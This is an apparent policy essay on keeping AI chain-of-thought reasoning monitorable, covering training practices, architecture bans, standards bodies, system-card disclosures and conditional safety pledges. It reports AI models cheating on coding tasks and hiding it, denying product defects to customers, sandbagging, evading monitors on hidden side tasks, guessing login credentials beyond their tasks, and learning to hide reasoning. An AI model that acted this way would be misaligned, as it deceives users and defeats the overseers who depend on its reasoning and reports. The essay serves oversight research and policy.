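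They also used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and a monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. The results were better for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied product defects to customers. Its denial rate fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

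Predictions of unsafe answers from undegraded models improved on all three safety benchmarks that Bakker and Anwar used. Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement, because the chains of thought became shorter.

These are good results for a first attempt, but Bakker and Anwar say more work is needed to show whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion. No training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to look monitorable while keeping the ability to conceal. The method would also become more expensive for agents that take many steps. Finally, a chain of thought can be informative in Bakker and Anwar's sense but still hard for a human to read.

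So a literal ban would have been premature. A narrower rule against rewarding or punishing a model for what a monitor finds in its chain of thought would permit both deliberative alignment and the new method, and it fits the 2025 evidence better. But it would also permit training a model to be brief, which made GPT-OSS-120B harder to monitor. Rules about specific training steps seem likely to keep missing others that have this effect, which is a reason to consider regulating how easy the trained model is to monitor instead.

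### A required outcome or a banned design

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed that an agreement directly target a model's ability to hide sophisticated sabotage. He argued that neuralese (reasoning in internal numbers instead of words) and training against the chain of thought matter almost entirely because they could help a model do this. Under his proposal, developers would use a model internally only if it could not carry out such sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when someone tried to bring out its full ability.

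Under this rule a developer could use any architecture. If a model failed, the developer could improve its monitoring, find a better way to read the model's internal workings, or undo the change that caused the failure. Someone who believes neuralese is harmless could accept the rule as readily as someone who thinks it is a disaster, since each expects the evidence to support them. The rule also concerns what a model could do, not what it chooses to do in a test, so it depends less on the model failing to notice the test, although a model that deliberately underperformed could still defeat it.

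One respondent agreed that this was better than no commitment but wanted to ban the architecture as well. Their main objection was that an outcome rule applies after a developer has trained a model, when hundreds of people may have worked on it and the company wants to use it. Staff would then argue about whether the test was fair and whether the latest improvement in monitoring was good enough, and the pressure would always be to deploy. Undoing an architecture means repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the respondent expected compromises, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability. Bakker and Anwar's method could be used this way, and nobody yet knows whether it would actually restore monitorability.

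The reply also pointed out that tests cover only the misbehaviour their designers thought of, whereas readable reasoning can reveal things nobody was looking for.

In response, another participant argued that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is clear evidence against it. That is often true, but the evidence might come too late. A new architecture might make unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation without making the first model much better at it. Suppose models can initially solve problems this way that take a person four minutes, and that this time doubles with each generation under the old design and triples under the new one. After one generation the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, a gap that critics could put down to noise. After three generations they are 32 and 108 minutes, and by then the developer has built several products on the new design.

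The participants also disagreed about which kind of rule is easier to write. One thought the terms "neuralese" and "unmonitorable reasoning" were too vague for rules to be enforced consistently. Another thought a ban could be precise if it covered only designs that allow an unlimited number of computing steps without written text. That ban would not cover a design with a few extra loops, the kind of change that caused the dispute over Astra, and its definition might need revising as designs improve. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes building models in compartments that overseers can monitor, with little expected loss of capability, so a ban should leave room for such designs.

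Astra was released despite a measured decline in monitorability, which supports the objection about timing. An outcome rule would therefore need an outside judge, or at least a threshold fixed before training begins. An architecture rule can apply earlier, when compliance is easier, but whoever writes it has to guess which designs will turn out to be dangerous. The reply's suggestion to use both rules makes sense for this reason, although it gives developers two rules to dispute.

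### Who writes AI standards

An agreement among researchers is not yet a standard, and the bodies that write standards have so far worked on other topics. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish joint AI standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff listed the main ones as ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management (2023), 42001 on management systems (2023), 42005 on impact assessments (2025) and 42006 on the bodies that audit management systems (2025). As of February 2026 there were no consensus standards for AI agents.

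In Europe, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards for AI through a joint committee. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's AI Act if the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act and publishes a reference to the standard. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its way works. Codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI, are separate voluntary documents.

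The process is slow. In October 2025, with several drafts running late, the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. One standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By comparison, Apollo assessed six new OpenAI models between November 2025 and July 2026.

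The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, helps industry write standards but doesn't impose them. Its initiative on AI agents covers security, identity and the protocols agents use to communicate.

These texts mostly cover how an organisation manages its work. None of them sets rules on what may enter a reward, whether a developer may train on a chain of thought, or how much reasoning a model may do without writing it down. A developer whose procedures were in order could therefore comply with all of them and still train its models to conceal their reasoning. The European quality management standard also applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to the training of frontier models as such.

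### Standardising measurement first

It may be better to start by agreeing on what developers measure and report. Reporting is much less of a burden than giving up an architecture, and the results would help to show which practices deserve a stricter rule. In July 2026, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public documentation about AI, and took comments until September. Developers could use a similar template to describe how they used chains of thought in training, and the template would not prescribe how they should use them. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose a small set of indicators regularly, for similar reasons.

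Even measurement can be standardised too soon. When Guan and colleagues released OpenAI's monitorability tests in April 2026, partly to help standardise measurement, they also corrected a fault in their own method. Late in one training run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging in one test, and the score from an earlier version of the method reflected random errors, which made sandbagging appear harder to monitor. The new version uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a real effect exists and the rest to calculate the score. A standard based on the December 2025 version would have been out of date within months. A reporting standard should therefore require developers to name the version they used and to recalculate older results when the method changes, as OpenAI did for several earlier models.

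Redwood Research proposed a more demanding form of reporting a week after Astra's release. Developers would share evidence about monitorability roughly every six months, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes partly answers the objection that a finished model is hard to abandon, since a company loses less by stopping work on a prototype. Each developer would also publish in advance the evidence it would need before accepting that a suspicious architecture was harmless, so that it would be harder to explain away the results later.

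If a stricter rule follows, it needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing agreements and asks what conditions should determine when limits on AI development are relaxed. The same question applies to a technical standard. With a fixed expiry date, a bad rule ends without anyone having to campaign for its removal. But a developer that knows a ban on recurrent depth will end in two years can have a design ready by then, which could lead to a sudden increase in unreadable reasoning.

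An evidence review avoids some of this, because the rule stays in force unless the evidence changes. For a ban on training against the chain of thought, the review could require that independent teams repeat the Bakker and Anwar result on frontier models and that the gains survive further training and attempts at evasion. Reviews would have to happen more often than ISO's usual five years, because Bakker and Anwar's paper appeared less than two years after the experiment that had made the ban look sensible.

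## Publishing training choices in system cards

Frontier developers can already report such measurements in system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe their testing, training and risks. The cards have no common format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. Developers also revise cards after publication. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions, rewrote parts of the section on alignment and added appendices on other products.

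Most of a system card describes how the finished model behaves. Anyone worried about scheming also needs to know whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the chain of thought, and in how many episodes, whether the architecture can reason at length without text, and what the developer removed from the training data. The first probably matters most, because Baker and colleagues found that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

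The general descriptions of training in recent cards answer little of this. OpenAI wrote that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic listed public, private and synthetic data and named "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. Neither passage discloses the architecture or whether the filters removed stories about treacherous AI. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the earlier Claude Mythos 5, lists architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card Anthropic published in November for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, titles the corresponding section "The Usual Model Training Summary".

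Developers can be more specific when they want to be. Elsewhere in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic admitted that some training tasks in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that the model had begun doing so in other such tasks. Anthropic then audited all these computer tasks and removed the faulty ones from future training.

### One disclosure over time

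In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said nothing about whether they trained against the chain of thought, while OpenAI said it did not. Anthropic's silence stood out because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough and had a section on the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. Greenblatt saw the silence as some evidence that Anthropic did train on reasoning and preferred not to mention it, but he thought it quite likely that the explanation was an oversight or habitual secrecy.

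Anthropic addressed the question in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 but apparently left it out of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, as another reader pointed out.

The disclosures of 2026 were more specific and less comfortable to make. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed some of the model's reasoning to the grader. Redwood Research estimates that this affected under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported another error that had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic had been candid in the Opus 4.6 card but had understated the exposure by a factor of 800 or more, because it hadn't yet found the larger error.

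In May 2026 OpenAI, which Greenblatt had rated above its rivals on this subject, reported that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models too. According to Redwood Research's review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had largely avoided this for Astra. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has headings for cheating during training and for the model's control over its reasoning, but none for graded reasoning, so a reader has to search more than 200 pages to find out whether the card mentions it. If every card had a fixed entry for graded reasoning, readers could at least see when a developer had left the information out.

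### Five links between reasoning and oversight

Davies and Bearman propose a fixed set of things to report. They treat monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, in which the later ones no longer matter if an earlier one fails, and they look for an indicator for each.

The chain of thought has to exist, and the model has to need it for complex reasoning. The indicator is whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning text and enough detail about the architecture to confirm that the model isn't doing that reasoning elsewhere. In the July 2026 version of Davies and Bearman's paper, Davies and Oliver Guest asked only for access to the text. Davies and Bearman added the request for architectural detail after Astra, a model that still writes a chain of thought but can do much more without one.

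The text also has to be readable. Developers would report its average legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They would use a model to grade the text and human ratings to calibrate the grader.

Readable text can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so the reasoning has to be faithful. Davies and Bearman want several tests here because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways:

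- A model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it. A tester can plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning admits it.
- The words may be padding that gives the model more steps in which to compute. A tester can alter the reasoning, and if the answer survives, the words weren't doing the work.
- A model may hide information in its choice of words. A paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning will then make its performance worse.

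Next, a monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, measured by the proportion that gets past it in standard scenarios. Finally, reading the chain of thought has to work better than watching actions alone. Developers would measure this "uplift" by comparing monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. If the uplift shrinks, either the reasoning has become too poor to help or action monitoring has improved, and Davies and Bearman think the priority of preserving the chain of thought should then be reviewed.

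### Why the training facts did not make the list

Davies and Bearman started with 21 candidate items and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether an outsider can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely a developer is to agree to publish it. Access to the chain of thought had the highest total, 22 out of 25. Architecture scored 17, with only 2 on the last criterion because it is sensitive product information.

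They then chose the best candidates within each condition rather than those with the highest totals overall. As a result, the list includes uplift, which totaled 16, but not reports of real incidents in which a model got past a monitor, which totaled 18.

Training pressure on the chain of thought, the fact Greenblatt had asked about, scored 12, and only one candidate scored lower. Davies and Bearman gave it 5 for informativeness, because it is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but 1 for verifiability and 2 on every other criterion. Their list therefore mostly covers the condition of the finished model and leaves out what the developer did to it.

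This is a sensible choice for a public document, but measurements of the finished model can miss problems. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, but Redwood Research described a problem the score could have missed. If a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The score would not change. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders could raise this possibility only because OpenAI had disclosed the grading.

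The scores are rough. Davies and Bearman defined only the ends of the scale, and one author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten outside researchers. A gap of a point or two means little, but the gap between 22 and 12 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

### What three developers report

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. The marks below are theirs.

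| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to reasoning and architecture | Partial: visible reasoning for one evaluator over ten business days | Partial: summaries of Astra's reasoning for AISI, many of them missing | Partial: may grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose |
| Readability | Partial: its own measures | Partial: its own measures | Partial: uses the proposed measure |
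| Faithfulness | Partial: scores for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit | Partial: its own tests | Partial: separate research papers |
| Detection | Partial: tests in which the model tries to avoid notice | Partial: an overall score, plus separate adversarial tests | Partial: tests including staged opportunities to misbehave |
| Uplift | Full: one sabotage test with and without the reasoning | Full: reported since GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 | Full: compares all three kinds of monitor |

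Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is true only loosely, since no developer earned a full mark on four of the five. Anthropic's full mark for uplift also looks generous. Its comparison comes from a single test, and reliance on a single method is a common reason for a "partial" elsewhere in the audit.

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare. In a test of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 evaded its monitor in 22% of attempts with reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview's figure was 15% in both settings, but it faced an older and weaker monitor, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

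The audit was also soon out of date, because on 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that the audit does not cover. Davies and Bearman want developers to report every quarter or with every release.

### From publication to a norm

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will change behaviour as well as inform people. Developers would know that their rivals were making the same sacrifices, a company's reputation would suffer if its models became harder to monitor, and policymakers would have evidence to act on.

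So far there is little sign that publication provides this assurance. Davies and Bearman deliberately let developers choose their own tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game, but this also makes results harder to compare. A rival learns little from a score it cannot reproduce or compare with its own. The results published in autumn 2026 were hardly reassuring either. Anthropic took its results for Mythos 5.1 as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported Astra's substantial decline two days later, and in October Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the reasoning still legible and informative. A developer reading these reports could easily conclude that a decline is now normal.

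Astra shows that disclosure can damage a company's reputation. It led to headlines such as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and Senator Chris Van Hollen publicly pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman concede that reputation alone may not be enough. Greenblatt's complaint was more successful, and Anthropic soon published the statement Greenblatt wanted. But adding a statement to a card takes little effort, whereas holding back a flagship model is a major sacrifice. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that criticism works when companies don't have to give up much to comply.

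Policymakers may benefit more from disclosure than rival companies do. A rule against letting monitorability fall needs a baseline and a method for measuring monitorability, and developers' reports provide a first version of both. A company that has published a measurement for a year would also struggle to call it impractical. A government with the right powers, unlike a competitor, can demand the data behind a published figure.

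### Reasons to say less

Developers have legitimate reasons for holding some of this back. Rivals could use raw reasoning text to train their own models, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Anthropic has suggested it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about an architecture if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but has also warned of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

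Commercial secrecy can hide the total number of training episodes, which readers need to judge how much a training practice affected a model. In Redwood's example, the grader penalises 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 15 in every million (the post gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a slip). In a training run of 10 million episodes, that would be 150 penalties, which might teach the model nothing. In a run of a billion, it would be 15,000. OpenAI knows the total but withheld it as commercially sensitive, and Redwood's reviewer called the scale of training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. As a partial substitute, OpenAI stated that all but one of its experiments on graded reasoning involved more affected samples than any of the released models, which gives readers a comparison without the total.

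Readers may also not trust what a developer publishes. OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that no direct training pressure pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. One critic replied that a developer could use such wording to mean only that it had not repeated the exact procedure of Baker and colleagues. Even an honest "we did not grade the reasoning" may not be enough, because training on the final output may also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its final output, to see whether the word would also become rarer in its reasoning. Redwood's reviewer notes that researchers have observed this kind of spillover and suspects that it may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but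 called the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence.

Openness can also make a company look worse than a rival that has found or published less. Redwood's post on Anthropic's errors drew on Anthropic's own reports and had "inadequate processes" in its title. It thanked Anthropic for publishing them but applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found the same kind of error. Greenblatt's answer was to criticise companies for staying silent, so that publishing bad news becomes the safer choice. That requires critics to track what companies have left out, which is much harder than reacting to an admission.

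### Letting outsiders check

Most of these objections are weaker if inspectors see more than the public does. Under Davies and Bearman's proposal, the public would see the scores. Governments, accredited researchers, independent verification bodies and evaluators working inside the companies would see raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture, on agreed terms. Greenblatt had suggested a similar arrangement in 2025, in which a group such as METR would examine the confidential facts and publish its conclusions.

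Developers already give outside reviewers some access. They gave METR raw chains of thought from internal models for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its account of the grading error and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing it. But reviewers with access don't always verify what a developer says. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and was meant to assess the model's research abilities, not compliance with Anthropic's policies.

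An inspector with access to the graders could check the claim that Davies and Bearman rated least verifiable. Redwood suggests rewriting only the reasoning in a sample of transcripts and seeing whether the grades change. Reading what the grader received in 100 random episodes would also almost certainly have exposed the error that affected 8% of episodes, since the chance of missing it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same sample would miss an error affecting 0.01% of episodes 99% of the time, so finding rare errors near the end of training would need a more targeted search.

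## Commitments that depend on rivals: Anthropic's scaling policy and the September 2026 pledges

Once developers can see what their rivals do, they can make conditional commitments, which are promises to adopt a practice if named rivals adopt it too. These address a developer's fear of bearing the burden alone, because the promise does not bind it if the others refuse. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a set of these commitments and withdrew an older promise that had not depended on what others did.

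### From a promise to pause to a plan and a recommendation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The original version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

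Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that structure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will argue for the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

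Anthropic's reason for changing the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

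The part of the table closest to scheming covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can rest on what the models cannot do. Later it would need some mix of restricted access, internal monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive. Anthropic itself plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the industry-wide standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Neither the recommendation nor Anthropic's plan specifies a training practice, such as keeping the chain of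 thought out of the reward.

Some obligations remain unconditional. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

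### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The commitments about competitors are in an appendix, and two of the three apply only to models Anthropic defines as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Progress compounds, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

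The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The case called "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when the race is closer and Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge this from outside, and will delay its own models until it does.

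The remaining scenario, "General upleveling", has no capability threshold. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it for about the same cost and effort as the competitor, or less. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to reach the same standard, but does not necessarily promise any delay.

This last scenario is the most likely to matter for anti-scheming practices soon. If a rival gave up recurrent depth, and doing so raised each company's computing costs by 20%, the cost condition would be met because it compares Anthropic's cost with the rival's and sets no upper limit. But Anthropic could keep releasing models with recurrent depth while it worked on an alternative. Anthropic would also need strong evidence of the rival's architecture, which outsiders did not have for GPT-6 Astra.

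In Appendix A, Anthropic does not promise to delay in what may be the most likely case, where it has a highly capable model, several rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not require it to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic also decides for itself when a scenario applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. It has revised the threshold for a highly capable model twice since February. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic argues that other factors might continue to hold progress back. This reasoning is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway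 acceleration, but AI could be doing a great deal of a company's research before either promise to delay took effect.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky anticipated that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He responded that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. By his account, the commitments were already conditional, and readers had thought them firmer than they were.

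A critic can accept all this and still regret the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a public promise before going ahead without adequate safeguards, and the embarrassment would have been a reason not to. Under the new one, it can go ahead and explain why in a Risk Report. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. If every developer says it cannot act alone, each can also cite the others' statements as evidence that it is right.

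Anthropic's record under the original policy gives some support to both sides. After the first year, it disclosed four small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late, which few companies would have published. But it also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that rushed evaluations were worse. A company that writes its own rules can always loosen one that has become inconvenient, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it had a good reason.

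### When it pays to adopt

A simple model with two developers shows when a conditional promise can help. Each developer decides whether to adopt a costly anti-scheming practice without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and combine profit, reputation and the benefit of a safer world.

| A developer's payoff | Rival adopts | Rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 8 | 3 |
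| It holds out | 6 | 5 |

Let p be the chance that the rival adopts. Adopting yields 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, on average, and holding out yields 6p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + p, so adopting is better when p exceeds one half. Both developers would prefer the outcome in which each gets 8, and only doubt about the other stops them. Economists call this an assurance game. A credible public statement, or anything else that raises p from 40% to 60%, can change the outcome without any penalty.

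Now suppose that a lone holdout gets 9 instead of 6, perhaps because it wins the careful developer's customers. Holding out then yields 5 + 4p, and adopting is better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't change the choice, because even a developer that is certain its rival will adopt gets 9 by holding out and only 8 by adopting.

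Enforcement can make adopting worthwhile even when the rival is less likely to adopt. If a holdout expects to lose F through fines or lost contracts, adopting is worthwhile when p, the probability that the rival adopts, exceeds 2 − F. An expected penalty of 1.5 brings that threshold back to one half, and one above 2 makes adopting worthwhile whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty for those they catch has to be twice as large to keep the expected penalty the same.

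Repeated dealings can also serve as a kind of enforcement. Suppose the two developers face the same choice with every generation of models, and each will stop cooperating for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in every later one. Cheating then brings no net gain if the developer values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before it. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the required figure rises to one half, which is a problem for practices that leave little trace in a finished model. This deterrent also fails if a developer thinks one round could decide the whole race, as it might if AI began to automate AI research.

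A binding conditional promise changes either game if each side can see what the other does. Both developers then get 8 or both get 5, so a developer risks nothing by signing. Anthropic can revise its commitments, so they are not binding in this sense.

Commitments that depend on rivals are also hard to get started. If every frontier developer copied the scenario about competitors with strong safety measures, each would wait for strong evidence that the others had already acted, and all of them could keep their commitments forever without adopting any new measures. To avoid this, one developer has to act first or all of them have to agree on a date.

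### The trouble with "all competitors"

The same scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one determined holdout is enough to release everyone else. If Anthropic had four such rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four complied would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With eight rivals it would be 43%. Full compliance could be more likely than this calculation suggests, because real companies are not independent and a scandal or a new law affects them all.

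Anthropic also has to be able to verify that its rivals comply. If it could confirm a rival's compliance only 80% of the time, its chance of confirming that all four had complied would fall to about 27%.

One remedy is to require most rivals to comply rather than all of them. If three of four rivals were enough, the chance of reaching the threshold would be about 95%, or 69% with the same imperfect evidence. But each company may then hope to be the exception. The threshold could therefore count market share or computing power as well as companies, so that it could not be met without the largest developer. The Paris climate agreement combined two thresholds in this way, entering into force once at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

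Adopting a practice in stages reduces what a company can lose by trusting the others. In the example above, a developer that adopts alone ends up with 3 instead of 5. If it could divide the practice into four equal steps and stop as soon as its rival failed to match one, it would lose only 0.5. Disclosure could come first, then inspection of the training process, then limits on architecture. Some choices are harder to divide. A developer can't, for example, train half a model with recurrent depth.

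Better verification would help with any threshold. If outside inspectors could confirm genuine compliance 95% of the time instead of 80%, the chance of confirming all four rivals would almost double, to 53%. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting in such inspectors.

### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argued for slower development of the most advanced models and warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but added that the details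 needed work.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the essay's proposals at several levels. Within the industry, Amodei wanted leading developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with the help of democratic governments. Internationally, the easiest step would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still, with a full pause last.

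Amodei's reasoning about China resembles Anthropic's commitment for the case in which it has the lead. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Former White House AI adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Refusing would prove little about their sincerity, because in the assurance game even a developer that sincerely prefers joint restraint declines to go alone, where its payoff would be 3 instead of 5. A better test is whether the companies took the steps they could take alone with little disadvantage.

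One of these was to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said the company could start work on safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Access on this scale would go much further than one evaluator's ten business days of access to the reasoning of Anthropic's models, and it might let outsiders check what the graders received during training.

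Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled and published the terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. Cohere competes with those companies, but the objection applies to any conditional agreement among a small group. Having fewer members makes it easier to reach agreement, but also to write standards that suit those members.

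The promise to slow down is much harder to check. Altman explained that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody outside a company knows how fast it could otherwise have gone. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models within ten weeks. They may have kept their word, since the releases might have come sooner without the pledge, but a pledge compatible with almost any release schedule gives a rival little assurance. OpenAI did make one visible sacrifice by postponing its stock market flotation, a delay Altman attributed to the amount of safety work still to do. But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

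### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

The accord is one page long. In it, the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are supposed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models and stop them from hacking into other systems (Duball, *White House,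 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

These terms could help with scheming, because an auditor examining alignment controls might ask how a company knows its model is not hiding something. But they describe how to supervise a company without specifying what it must do in training. The reported terms also don't limit the pace of development, although Amodei had called for a limit earlier that month in an essay that Musk agreed with.

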